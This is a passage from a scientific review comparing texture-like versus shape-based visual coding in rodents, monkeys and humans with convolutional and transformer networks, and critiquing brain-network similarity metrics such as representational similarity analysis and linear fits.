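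Recordings from 736 neurons in three visual areas of the mouse cortex matched the behaviour. No neuron signalled the square consistently across all the patterns. A linear readout could locate the square well when the stripes were crossed, less well when they were misaligned, and hardly at all with natural textures. Mouse V1 also has cells that respond to changes in texture, but these would help locate the square only if its texture differed from the background's.

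Luongo and colleagues found the same order of difficulty in VGG-16 as in mice. A linear readout from the network's middle and later convolutional layers located the square best with crossed stripes and worst with natural textures. A simpler model with one layer of oriented filters could locate it only with crossed stripes. VGG-16's additional layers therefore matter for the misaligned stripes, and the comparison suggests that mice may use similar feedforward processing.

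However, matching the ranking is not very demanding, because three conditions have only six possible orders. VGG-16 also processes each picture separately, so it cannot use motion, which makes its poor result with natural textures almost inevitable. The eyes and brains of mice do register motion, so their performance may be limited by something else, even though the ranking is the same.

The mice in this study were poor at segmenting images by motion and fell back on memorised patterns. Luongo and colleagues compare them with texture-biased networks, which makes the study easy to misread as evidence that mice see the world as a bag of textures. Memorising a picture may well require knowing where its light and dark blotches lie, in which case the mice were not ignoring arrangement. It might also require only one blotch near the edge of the screen, which would be local reliance. The experiment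 did not distinguish these possibilities and never set texture against shape, so strictly speaking it tested none of the three properties.

*Mice recognize 3D objects from recalled 2D pictures, support for picture-object equivalence* also gives some evidence on whether mice notice how the parts of a picture are arranged. Ten mice explored a picture of a toy-like monkey and returned a day later. Mice normally spend more time exploring things that are new to them. These mice explored a scrambled version of the picture more than the original, and about as much as an entirely new picture, so they had evidently noticed the change, without any reward for doing so. They may have been responding to the false edges created by scrambling, so the result does not show that they remembered the layout of the whole object.

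### How complex is rat vision?

Rats have done better than mice in many object-recognition experiments. In an influential study by Zoccolan and colleagues, rats learned to distinguish two objects and then recognised them at new combinations of size and rotation. This seemed to require an advanced representation of shape. In *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats*, Vinken and Op de Beeck (2021) tested that assumption by giving the same images to artificial networks.

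They trained a linear classifier on the activity of each network layer, using the images the rats had trained on, and tested it on the new views. Activity from the first convolutional layer was enough for nearly perfect accuracy, and even a classifier trained on raw pixels alone got 89 per cent of the new views right. The task therefore did not require a sophisticated representation of the objects, though the rats may have had one.

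Vinken and Op de Beeck also examined how well each layer predicted which views the rats found harder. The first layer explained about 35 to 50 per cent of the variation in difficulty, and later convolutional layers explained more than 80 per cent. So although a simple strategy was enough for the task, the rats' pattern of success looked more like that of a deeper layer.

In *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans*, Schnell, Leemans and colleagues (2023) used a network to help design a harder task. Eleven rats and 45 people had to distinguish a concave shape with three spheres in a horizontal row from a convex shape whose spheres were not aligned. They then saw the objects rotated, resized, moved or lit differently.

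Rats used both differences, choosing correctly 79 per cent of the time when the two objects differed only in concavity and 68 per cent when they differed only in the alignment of the spheres. The second result is evidence that rats are sensitive to the arrangement of parts, although a rat could also solve the task by watching one place where only one of the objects has a sphere.

On the nine sets of new images, people averaged 94 per cent correct and rats 62 per cent. The two species also found different image pairs difficult. Their accuracies correlated at only 0.18 across pairs, though noise in the data would have limited the correlation to about 0.60 even with identical strategies. Among the pairs that Schnell and colleagues had selected using the network, rats did better on those that its early layers handled well, and people did better on those that required its higher layers.

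Simple cues explained some of the rats' choices. The rats' accuracy correlated with the difference in brightness between the two objects (0.39) and with their pixel-by-pixel similarity (0.34), where the highest possible correlation was about 0.58. These cues are simpler than shape, but neither is the same as texture, because average brightness contains no spatial pattern and pixel similarity depends on where each pixel lies.

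Another kind of simple cue is the difference in brightness between whole regions. In a photograph of a face, for example, the eyes are usually darker than the forehead. The vision scientist Pawan Sinha proposed a face detector based on 12 such comparisons, which hold under most kinds of lighting. In *The importance of contrast features in rat vision*, Schnell, Vinken and Op de Beeck (2023) trained ten rats to choose faces over other pictures, then tested them on new pictures in which 1, 6 or all 12 of these comparisons held.

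Overall, the rats were right on 50.45 per cent of the new pairs, no better than guessing. The average was this low partly because the test included pairs where the comparisons were useless or favoured the wrong picture. The rats did slightly better than chance when the face satisfied all 12 conditions and the other picture only 1 or 6. They did worse than chance when the face satisfied 6 and the other picture 12. A version of the model that also measured the strength of each contrast correlated at 0.37 with accuracy across individual pairs, and the reliability of the data was 0.54.

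Contrast features therefore influenced the rats but did not explain how they had learned the task. If the rats had used only these features in training, their accuracy on the easiest new pairs should have been much closer to that on the training pictures. Contrast features also differ from a bag of local features because they compare fairly large regions in particular positions. Swapping the eyes and the forehead, for example, would reverse the comparison between them.

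*Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* (2025) argues that rats have more advanced visual abilities and that earlier comparisons gave networks an unrealistically clear view. The researchers blurred the images and added noise to match rats' eyesight, and shifted and tilted them to imitate the animals' head movements. Because rats often make careless errors that networks do not, they compared how accuracy varied across views in rats and in each layer of VGG-16, rather than average scores.

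The middle layers of VGG-16 accounted well for how rats coped with changes in an object's size, position and rotation. Only the final layers tolerated partly hidden objects and outlines as the rats did. When an object's appearance changed, the rats also relied on the same distinctive features more consistently than the network did.

This conflicts less with the results of Vinken and Op de Beeck than it seems to. They had shown that simple processing was enough for several earlier tasks, most of which involved few objects and moderate changes. The 2025 results include harder conditions, in which simple processing did not seem to be enough. Although it took the last layers of VGG-16 to match the rats' performance, this is not evidence that the rat brain has equivalent stages. The rats' ability in the harder conditions might come from feedback connections, for example, which VGG-16 does not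 have.

The consistent features are good evidence that rats depend on particular parts of an object. They do not show whether the relative positions of those parts matter, because testing that would require moving the parts. None of these rat studies gave the animals a choice between the shape of one object and the texture of another, so they cannot establish a texture bias. The outline results do show that rats can use contours to recognise objects without surface texture, although a short stretch of contour may be enough when there are only two objects to tell apart.

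## Texture-like coding in the visual systems of monkeys and humans

Away from the centre of gaze, the human visual system often doesn't keep careful track of how an object's parts fit together, although people who see a cat with elephant skin nearly always call it a cat. Even the cortical areas that respond most strongly to objects seem to register which features a picture contains better than how those features are arranged.

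### Crowding and pooled statistics

Someone looking at a fixed point can usually name a single letter shown off to one side. In an effect called crowding, the same letter becomes very hard to name when other letters surround it, although it is no smaller or fainter. Observers still see strokes and corners but cannot tell which strokes belong together. Bouma's law, a rule of thumb, states that neighbouring letters interfere with a letter when they are closer to it than about half its distance from the point of gaze. A letter 10 degrees from the point of gaze therefore needs about 5 degrees of free space around it.

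Freeman and Simoncelli (2011), in *Metamers of the ventral stream*, explained crowding with a model of the pathway from V1 towards IT. The model applies filters of many sizes and orientations, much as V1 does, then multiplies pairs of filter outputs and averages the products within overlapping regions. These averages resemble the entries of a Gram matrix, except that each region has its own set. The regions grow in proportion to their distance from the gaze:

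$$d=s\,e$$

Here $d$ is the width of a region, $e$ is its distance from the gaze and $s$ is a constant. If $s$ is 0.5, a region is 1 degree wide at 2 degrees from the gaze and 10 degrees wide at 20 degrees.

Averaging discards a feature's position inside its region, but the model preserves which region the feature came from. It therefore resembles many small bags of features, each fixed in place, rather than a single bag. A face far from the gaze may fall within one region, so the order of its eyes and mouth is lost. The same face near the gaze covers many regions and mostly keeps its layout. The scale at which the model is insensitive to arrangement thus depends on where a person is looking. This insensitivity does not imply a texture bias, because the averages describe fragments of contour as well as surface detail.

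To test the model, Freeman and Simoncelli started from random noise and changed the pixels until every region had the same averages as in a photograph. Different starting noise gave different pictures with the same averages. If the brain kept only these averages, the pictures would be metamers (physically different images that look the same) for someone who kept looking at the centre. Observers could not tell the pictures apart until $s$ exceeded about 0.5. Receptive fields in V2 grow at roughly this rate, so Freeman and Simoncelli concluded that V2 holds this kind of description.

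In *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) objected that the experiment had compared synthesised pictures only with each other. Two jumbled pictures may be hard to tell apart even if each is easy to tell from the photograph. When Wallis and colleagues included the photographs, people easily spotted the synthesised versions at V2's scaling. People stopped seeing the difference only when the regions were no larger than V1 receptive fields. Wallis and colleagues suggest that people also group parts into objects and surfaces, which averaging within separate regions would not reproduce.

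The size of the regions also depends on what the model averages. For people not to notice the difference, the regions must be about a quarter as wide in a model that averages brightness as in one that averages the strength of striped patterns. A single match between region size and the size of receptive fields in one brain area is therefore weak evidence that the area sets the limit.

People notice the effects of averaging much less in pure textures than in scenes. The 2011 model used statistics from a texture-synthesis method by Portilla and Simoncelli. When observers saw small patches briefly and slightly off to the side, they could not distinguish 11 of 12 natural textures from versions made with that method, or 10 of 12 from versions made with VGG-19's features. Pooled statistics thus describe well how people see gravel out of the corner of the eye, but they leave out something that people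 notice in a street scene.

### Texture statistics in V2

The idea that the visual system describes textures by statistics goes back to Béla Julesz. He proposed that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if the relations between pairs of pixels are the same in both. He and his colleagues later disproved this by constructing pairs of textures that matched even in the relations among three pixels but were easy to tell apart. Portilla and Simoncelli kept the statistical approach but measured correlations between the outputs of oriented filters instead of between pixels.

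Their method also gives physiologists a useful control. One can take a synthesised texture and randomise how its component waves line up, which leaves the same amount of contrast at each orientation and size but destroys the bumps, edges and crossings. A neuron that responds more to the texture than to this matched noise must be sensitive to how features combine. The usual measure is a modulation index:

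$$M=\frac{r_{\text{texture}}-r_{\text{noise}}}{r_{\text{texture}}+r_{\text{noise}}}$$

where each $r$ is the neuron's response. If a neuron fires 56 times per second for the texture and 44 times for the noise, $M$ is 12/100, or 0.12.

Other researchers had measured the same average in macaque V2, as Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018) report in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*. The recordings covered 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2, with textures based on 15 photographs. The average in V1 was about zero. Movshon and Simoncelli (2015), in *Representation of naturalistic image structure in the primate visual cortex*, likewise describe V1 as relatively insensitive to these statistics. Kim, Bair and Pasupathy (2018), in *Neural representation of perceptual texture dimensions in macaque area V4*, report that local orientation and stripe width are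 enough to explain how V1 responds to textures, but that explaining responses in V2 and V4 also requires correlations between filters.

Laskar and colleagues then measured the same index in the first two layers of a version of AlexNet.

| System | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque cortex (V1, V2) | about 0.00 | about 0.12 |
| AlexNet, trained | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| AlexNet, random weights in layer 2 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
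| AlexNet, random weights in both layers | −0.02 | 0.01 |

AlexNet shows the same increase from one stage to the next, and most of it disappears when random weights replace the trained ones. Nobody designed AlexNet to prefer textures to matched noise, so this is fairly good evidence of convergence. The agreement is only rough, though, because different textures drove V2 and the network most strongly.

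Laskar and colleagues tried to improve the match by searching for 103 units in the second layer whose average responses to the 15 textures resembled those of the V2 neurons. The search reduced the error from 0.37 for randomly chosen units to 0.03. A close fit was likely if the layer contained any variety, because only 15 averages had to match and the search could choose among many more units. However, the same search in the first layer left an error of 0.61, so the procedure did not guarantee a close fit.

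V2 neurons are more sensitive than V1 neurons to the local arrangement of features, so "texture coding" is a slightly misleading name for what V2 does. Texture and matched noise differ in how local features line up, and V2 neurons distinguish them while V1 neurons hardly do. V2 neurons also respond more consistently than V1 neurons to different samples of one texture, in which the same combinations of features occur in different places. In the Gram-matrix example, these two properties correspond to detecting that dark spots and yellow fur coincide, with less sensitivity to where they coincide.

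### Scrambled objects in human cortex

Some regions later in the human visual pathway respond more to one category than to others. The fusiform face area, for example, responds most to faces. Many researchers believe that object perception depends on these category-selective regions. If so, the regions' responses should differ between a picture of an object and one with the same features in the wrong places. Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) tested this with brain imaging in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*.

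The researchers made the scrambled pictures with an extension of the Gram-matrix method of texture synthesis. Matching statistics from deeper network layers preserved more complex features, and matching them within smaller regions of the image kept features closer to their original places. This let the researchers vary the complexity of features separately from their arrangement, which is not possible by cutting a photograph into tiles.

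In the odd-one-out task, people saw a photograph of an object alongside scrambled versions with similar complex features, and had to pick the image that differed from the others. They easily picked the original photograph.

Jagadeesh and Gardner then built "observer models" that performed the task using only measured brain activity. The brain scanner records a signal related to blood oxygen from thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels. An observer model compares the patterns of activity that the images produce and picks the image whose pattern is least like the others. An invented example with three voxels shows how such a model can fail:

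| Image | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Mean squared distance to the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real object | 4 | 6 | 3 | 11.5 |
| Scramble A | 7 | 5 | 1 | 19.5 |
| Scramble B | 2 | 5 | 1 | 17 |

The model picks scramble A because voxel 1 happens to respond very differently to the two scrambles. Voxels 2 and 3 distinguish the real object from both scrambles, but the difference in voxel 1 outweighs theirs.

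Observer models built from the category-selective regions failed to identify the real object, as did a model of macaque IT and several convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Noisy measurements do not fully explain the observer models' failure, because the same models could predict human performance when the task was to sort pictures into categories. Information about which features a picture contains was apparently enough for sorting but not for finding the correctly assembled object.

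The networks' failure is the least surprising part of the result, because the scrambling algorithm had matched the features of a network trained on ImageNet, and other networks with similar training would probably find the pictures hard to tell apart. The method did not guarantee the same outcome in the human brain. The main uncertainty about the brain result is resolution, since a voxel combines the activity of a very large number of neurons. If neighbouring neurons preferred different arrangements, their preferences could cancel out within the voxel even though each neuron was selective.

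Jagadeesh and Gardner also found that the voxel responses contained some of the missing information. When they weighted the voxels differently for each image, the resulting representation was more selective for the natural arrangement. In the example above, giving voxel 1 a weight of zero reduces the scrambles' mean distance to 2.5 and the real object's to 5, so the model now picks correctly.

This readout is image-specific, so weights that single out a properly assembled dog may not work for a chair. The brain would have to select the weights before it had finished recognising the object. It might learn suitable weights for familiar things, or adjust them while a person attends to part of a scene. Jagadeesh argues for the role of attention in his doctoral thesis, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (2022), which describes visual cortex as a configurable set of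 texture-like features that attention transforms into a form better suited to perceiving objects.

### Other evidence from the human brain

Several kinds of human data are consistent with the claim that texture statistics explain much of the activity in object areas. Models that use only Portilla and Simoncelli's statistics can predict some of the activity in early visual areas and category-selective ones. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, used features that artificial networks extracted from pictures to predict electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Features from texture-synthesised versions of the pictures predicted the activity as well as features from the originals. A network's success in predicting human brain activity may therefore come partly from texture information, which would leave its handling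 of shape largely untested.

*Smooth versus Textured Surfaces* (Echavarria, Nasr and Tootell, 2016) seems to contradict this. It found that the lateral occipital area, a human region that responds to objects, prefers smooth surfaces to textured ones. The fusiform face area has a similar preference, and both areas responded more to clear faces than to otherwise identical freckled ones. But an area that prefers smooth surfaces is still responding to surface statistics, and the researchers had used a texture model to predict which pictures the lateral occipital area would prefer. The result counts against the idea that object areas respond most to rich textures, but it doesn't show that they encode the layout of an object's parts.

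The human brain also processes shape and surface texture partly in different areas. Judging texture activates an area near the collateral sulcus, a groove on the underside of the brain, while judging shape activates lateral occipital cortex. Brain damage can impair one ability and spare the other. One patient, D.F., did well on a texture task but only guessed on a shape task, and another, M.S., showed the reverse. So although texture statistics predict activity in many areas of the human brain, a single texture-like code is too simple a description of it.

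### Recordings from V4 and IT in monkeys

Electrodes in monkeys can record individual neurons, which brain imaging in people cannot do. Most recent work testing shape against texture has appeared only as conference or workshop abstracts, so its results are preliminary.

In *Selectivity of neurons in macaque V4 for object and texture images*, Lieber (2025) used Portilla and Simoncelli's method to create a gradual series from a photograph to a fully scrambled texture. The method matched the photograph's statistics within regions of different sizes. Small regions kept most features near their original places, while a region as large as the photograph let them move anywhere.

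V4 neurons responded as strongly to the scrambled pictures as to the photographs. But as a population, they were 50 per cent better at distinguishing two photographs than two scrambled pictures, so V4 responses contain information that depends on intact structure. This fits earlier evidence that some V4 neurons encode solid shape. The advantage was fragile, because even light scrambling made the pictures hard to distinguish from fully scrambled ones. A V4 neuron's response may depend on the precise alignment of a contour's pieces, in which case moving them slightly would be nearly as disruptive as moving them far.

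Zhivago and Arun (2014), in *Texture discriminability in monkey inferotemporal cortex predicts human texture perception*, found that textures people easily told apart also produced distinct patterns of activity in monkey IT. For some pairs of textures, people see a patch of one stand out against a background of the other more than the reverse. These pairs also had asymmetric effects on firing rates in IT. The results make a strong case that IT encodes texture in a way relevant to perception, but the experiment did not put texture in conflict with shape.

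Jagadeesh and Livingstone (2024), in *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex*, tested shape against texture directly, using new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. They recorded responses in macaque IT to a sample image and to two others, one with the same shape and one with the same texture, and counted whichever produced the more similar response as the match. The match was consistently the image with the same texture, and this bias was about as strong as in artificial networks. Texture was also easier than shape to decode from the neurons, although both reliably affected the responses.

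The monkeys did not make these choices, so the result shows how similar their neural responses were, not what the animals would do. The result may also depend on the changes in pose. Two views of one shape have different outlines, so they could produce less similar responses than two objects with the same surface. A neural code for shape could exist but contribute less to overall similarity, as voxels 2 and 3 did in the invented example.

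Electrode placement could matter too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel and Integrated Processing of Shape and Texture in Primate Inferotemporal cortex*, compared fur with wood to find regions of macaque IT that prefer animal textures, and silhouettes of animals with those of inanimate objects to find regions that prefer animal shapes. In the middle part of IT, the texture and shape regions lay side by side with little overlap, and electrode recordings confirmed two distinct groups of neurons. Further forward, the regions overlapped considerably and neurons combined both preferences.

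If this pattern holds up, texture bias could vary between neighbouring patches of IT. The combined preferences further forward might also give the brain a better basis for judging whole objects, although a neuron that responds to both an animal's fur and its silhouette does not necessarily encode how the animal's parts are arranged. A silhouette contains small curves as well as an overall outline, and VGG-19 could recognise most scrambled silhouettes from those curves.

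### Macaques and conflicting cues

Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, gave monkeys a version of the cat-with-elephant-skin test. They trained two macaques to choose between two objects, using everyday photographs of ten categories, then tested them on the cue-conflict images made by Geirhos and colleagues. When shape and texture agreed, accuracy ranged from 80 to 89 per cent, depending on the object. When an image had the shape of an elephant and the texture of chairs, the macaques chose the elephant only 14 per cent of the time.

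Guessing between two options would give 50 per cent, so with this combination the animals were reliably choosing the other option. If that option was the chair, they followed texture in 86 per cent of their choices. Other combinations of shape and texture gave different results, and Zaidi and Kar conclude that macaques rely on shape less consistently than people do. Zaidi and Kar singled out the elephant and chair as a particularly sharp drop, so the 86 per cent figure does not measure the animals' average preference.

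The chair texture comes from pictures of many chairs, so it contains small chairs or pieces of them. A macaque that chose "chair" might have recognised the shape of a chair leg, for example, which would show reliance on local features but not necessarily on texture in the strict sense.

The animals' training may explain part of the difference from people. In the training photographs, as in ImageNet, skin texture and outline both indicated the right choice, so a macaque had no reason to favour the outline. People have named objects all their lives and already know that a stone cat statue is still, in some sense, a cat.

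Zaidi and Kar also compared the monkeys' mistakes with activity in IT and found a consistency of 0.36. This modest agreement suggests that texture-like activity in IT has some influence on what monkeys choose. The gap between neural responses and behaviour may be smaller in macaques than the comparison with people would imply.

### Texture perception and Brain-Score

If primate cortex and convolutional networks both use texture-like features, the networks that best resemble the brain might have the most human-like descriptions of texture. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* tested this with 12 networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, Inception-v3, two VGGs, three DenseNets and five ResNets.

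The test used 5,640 photographs of textures, which people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped", "blotchy" and "woven". For each network, de Paolis and colleagues computed every photograph's Gram matrices in five layers and measured the distances between the matrices of different photographs. A clustering algorithm then divided the photographs into 47 groups without the human labels. If a network's Gram matrices reflected the human classes well, each group would contain mainly one class.

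The researchers measured the agreement as mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about a photograph's class $X$ that comes from knowing its group $Y$:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the class before the group is known, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty afterwards. With four equally common classes, $H(X)$ is 2 bits. If each group contained equal numbers from two of the classes, 1 bit of uncertainty would remain, so the mutual information would be 1 bit. With 47 classes, the maximum mutual information is $\log_2 47$, or about 5.5 bits.

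The best result was about 2.7 bits, roughly half the maximum of 5.5, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely classes. Deeper layers generally did better than early ones. The maximum is a demanding standard because the human labels are words, and one photograph may reasonably fit several of them, so even two people who sorted the photographs independently would probably not agree perfectly.

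De Paolis and colleagues compared these results with Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks that measures how closely a network resembles the primate object-recognition system. The neural benchmarks test how well a network's activity predicts recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and the behavioural ones test how well its answers match those of people in object-recognition tasks. The overall score is an average of the benchmark scores.

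| Brain-Score measure | Correlation with texture information |
|---|---|
| Overall average | −0.13 |
| All neural benchmarks | −0.17 |
| Behaviour | −0.03 |
| V1 | −0.23 |
| V2 | −0.26 |
| V4 | −0.06 |
| IT | −0.10 |

None of the correlations is statistically significant, but with only 12 networks, a correlation would have to be above about 0.58 or below about −0.58 to pass the usual test. For the overall average, a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.66 to 0.48, so the data are compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment of this size would detect it only a little more than a third of the time.

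Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the 12 networks as independent. Five are ResNets that differ mainly in depth, and all 12 were trained on the same photographs. The results rule out a very strong positive relation among ordinary ImageNet networks, if Gram-matrix clusters fairly measure how a network represents texture. But they don't justify the paper's broader conclusion that texture perception uses mechanisms that object-recognition networks don't capture, because a network could contain all the necessary information about texture in a form that distances between Gram matrices don't detect.

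*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a partly different team, measured human perception more directly. The team made three synthetic versions of each natural texture: one made of simple black and white squares, one generated with Portilla and Simoncelli's method, and one with the VGG-19 method. In each trial, each of 51 people saw three grey images for a fifth of a second and had to find the odd one out. Two images were of the same kind, for example natural textures, and the third was of another kind.

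The researchers compared networks by checking whether images that are close together in one network are also close together in another. For each of $N$ images, they found its nearest neighbour in network $A$ and looked up that neighbour's rank, $r^B$, among the image's neighbours in network $B$:

$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^B_i$$

If every nearest neighbour is the same in both networks, all the ranks are 1 and the result is $2/N$, which is almost zero. If the networks are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the result is close to 1.

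Three transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and the image generator iGPT) agreed closely with one another on every kind of texture. VGG-19 agreed with them fairly well on photographs of objects, less well on natural textures and poorly on synthetic ones. The transformers also predicted the human judgements better than VGG-19 did.

De Paolis and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be responsible, but a single convolutional network from 2014, VGG-19, is a poor representative of its kind. One of the synthesis methods also deliberately matched VGG-19's features, which may have made its responses to natural textures and their synthetic versions unusually similar. The paper treats all four networks as trained on ImageNet, whereas the standard versions of CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on much larger collections. Comparing a transformer with a modern convolutional network trained on the same images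 would be more informative.

### Where a preference for shape could arise

Human object areas appear to have a texture-like code, yet people choose shape in cue-conflict tests. These findings could be reconciled if the preference for shape arises in the readout. AlexNet showed a similar separation between representation and choice, since its answers favoured texture even though its last convolutional stage carried shape information. Human vision may do the opposite, giving a large weight to shape information that contributes little to the overall activity.

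Jagadeesh and Gardner's image-specific readout shows that such weighting could work in principle. Jagadeesh and Livingstone also suggest that the preference for shape may require further processing, perhaps after IT. But fitting a readout to the data is not evidence that the brain uses one, and nobody has yet traced these weights through the areas that receive input from human object cortex.

Any such process would have to be quick, because people in the cue-conflict experiment chose shape after a brief glimpse. Attention could contribute if people had prepared to look for an outline before the picture appeared. Slowly testing different weights until an object made sense seems less likely.

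A flexible readout should also let people switch to using texture when asked. People found this hard with the cue-conflict images, but the textures in those images were often unrecognisable. Repeating the experiment with clearer textures would be a better test.

The mismatch may also be smaller than it seems, because the evidence comes from different species and methods. The clearest comparison of shape and texture in neural responses comes from macaques, which sometimes choose by texture. The evidence for human cortex comes from a test of whether features are correctly arranged, which differs from a choice between a cat's shape and an elephant's skin. A region could detect misplaced parts poorly and still respond more to the cat's contour than to the elephant's skin.

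Researchers could help separate these possibilities by training the same macaques to choose first by shape and later by texture, while recording from the same IT neurons. If the animals' choices reversed but the IT responses stayed much the same, the preference would have to come from how later areas use those responses. If the responses changed too, training or attention would already be altering the code in IT.

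## What a likeness between networks and animals can show

Claims that an artificial network resembles a brain are usually based on a score for how similarly the two respond to the same photographs. Two kinds of score are common, and both can be high even when the two systems work differently.

### How the scores are calculated

Representational similarity analysis starts by measuring how differently a system responds to each pair of images:

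$$D_{ij}=\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the list of responses to image $i$, which can come from the units of a network layer or the voxels of a brain area. The score is the correlation between the two systems' tables of distances, called similarity matrices. Computing it doesn't require matching individual units to voxels.

Fitted linear prediction instead chooses the weights $W$ that best turn network activity into brain activity, by minimising

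$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

where $X$ holds the network's responses, one row per image, and $Y$ holds the brain's. The second term penalises large weights, which keeps the fit from following noise in the recordings. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and measured activity on images left out of the fitting.

A hypothetical example shows how both scores can mislead. One system counts features, so it outputs the number of wheels in a picture, while another responds to their arrangement, giving 2 if a frame joins two wheels and 0 otherwise.

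| Picture | Feature-counter | Arrangement-reader |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 2 | 2 |
| Another bicycle | 2 | 2 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle with its parts scrambled | 2 | 0 |

On the first three pictures, the two systems have identical similarity matrices, and a single weight of 1 predicts either from the other. They differ only on the scrambled bicycle, which the feature-counter groups with the bicycles and the arrangement-reader groups with the cat.

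Accuracy has the same weakness. Suppose the feature-counter and the arrangement-reader each get 90 of 100 natural images right. Because each makes only 10 errors, they must be both right or both wrong on at least 80 of the images, however differently they work. On scrambled versions, the feature-counter gets 88 right and the arrangement-reader gets 20. They can now be both right on at most 20 images and both wrong on at most 12, for a total of 32. The difference didn't show on the natural images because wheels and frames nearly always occur together in them.

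Fitting can also hide a texture bias. For example, a network and a brain area might both carry one texture signal and one shape signal, with texture three times as strong as shape in the network and shape three times as strong as texture in the brain area. Two objects that differ only in texture would then be far apart in the network (a squared distance of 9) and close together in the brain area (1), so the similarity matrices would disagree. A linear fit would remove the disagreement by dividing the network's texture signal by three and multiplying its shape signal by three, and the network would then predict the brain area perfectly.

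### Nine networks and human IT

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, measured how much of a network's score comes from training and how much from fitting. They used existing brain scans of 24 people viewing 62 pictures of faces, objects and places to build a similarity matrix for human IT. They also built one for each of nine convolutional networks with 8 to 201 layers, and for copies of these networks with random weights.

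To fit a network to the brain, the researchers reduced each layer to the 100 patterns of activity that varied most across a separate set of photographs. They then weighted these patterns so that the network's distances matched the human ones as closely as possible, and tested the result on images and people not used in the fitting. The table gives the average share of the explainable variation in human IT that the networks accounted for. Explainable variation excludes noise and differences between people.

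| Networks | Features at their original strength | Features reweighted to fit IT |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 12% | 21% |
| Trained on ImageNet | 19% | 48% |

(The paper gives the improvement from reweighting the trained networks as 124 per cent, which implies a starting point of about 21 per cent instead of 19.)

Training improved the networks' match to the brain, but reweighting their features improved it more. Storrs and colleagues conclude that ImageNet training gives networks useful features, but not in the proportions found in the brain. Texture bias depends on those proportions, so a score computed after reweighting is a poor way to look for it.

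After training and fitting, the nine networks differed from one another no more than the people did. Neither depth nor accuracy on ImageNet predicted which network matched IT best. MobileNet scored lowest before training and fitting and highest afterwards. Storrs and colleagues suggest that the networks' shared design, a deep series of local filters with signals running in one direction, matters more than their differences.

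That is plausible, but the networks were less diverse than the paper's title suggests, because all nine were convolutional and trained on the same ImageNet task. Three of them also predicted people's data about as well as people predicted one another, so these data could hardly have revealed a better model. The pictures showed only intact objects on a plain grey background, so they could not have distinguished a system that counts features from one that uses how the features are arranged.

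In *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) used more varied images and did not refit the features. Their 14 networks accounted for at most about 60 per cent of the explainable variation in higher object areas. A few, including AlexNet and VGG-16, seemed to match the early visual areas fully when people looked at real objects, but each experiment had only six to ten people and could have missed a moderate shortfall. The full match disappeared with artificial objects. Higher areas appeared to group these objects by both local and global shape, whereas the networks relied mainly on local shape.

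Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam also tested the ResNet-50s trained on stylised images. These networks' similarity matrices were no closer to the brain's than those of the standard ResNet-50, and in several cases were further away. A network can therefore make much more human-like choices between shape and texture without becoming more brain-like by this measure.

Two systems can get a high similarity score before either has learned anything. In a comparison of language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. The measure was centred kernel alignment, another way of comparing similarity matrices, on which identical representations score 1. The untrained models shared an architecture, which was apparently enough to produce their high score.

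### Using one animal to predict another

A one-way fit also fails to detect anything in the network that the brain lacks. Suppose a brain area carries only a shape signal, and a network carries the same signal plus an unrelated texture signal of equal strength. A fit from network to brain can predict the brain area perfectly by giving texture a weight of zero, but a fit from brain to network can predict only half of the network's variation.

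Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose comparing a network with a brain the way one would compare two brains. They first look for the strictest set of functions that maps one animal's responses onto another's as accurately as possible. They then use the same kind of function to map between the network and the brain in both directions. If the network is a good model, these mappings should be about as accurate as those between two animals.

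Comparing one mouse with another gives a reason for choosing one type of fit between a network and a mouse over another. If the neurons of two mice do not match one to one, it would be unfair to require every network unit to match a single neuron. A very flexible fit would be too generous if a stricter one is enough to map one mouse's neurons onto another's.

To find suitable functions, Thobani and colleagues began with copies of AlexNet trained from different random starting weights. The total input to each unit in one copy was close to a weighted sum of the inputs to units in another. The relationship was less simple after each unit had applied its activation function, which turns its input into its output. A mapping that undid the activation function, applied a linear fit and then reapplied the function worked better. An approximate version also improved on ordinary linear prediction in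 recordings from 31 mice. In human brain scans, ordinary linear prediction did best, possibly because scans are too coarse to show the effect. A stricter method that pairs individual units or neurons predicted poorly in all three cases.

Thobani and colleagues compared ordinary networks with topographic ones, which training encourages to place units with similar responses near each other, as in the visual cortex. The two kinds did about equally well when the researchers used the networks to predict human brain responses. When they instead predicted the networks' responses from the brain, topographic networks with a moderate amount of this spatial pressure did clearly better. Some near-ties in earlier comparisons may therefore result from testing prediction in only one direction.

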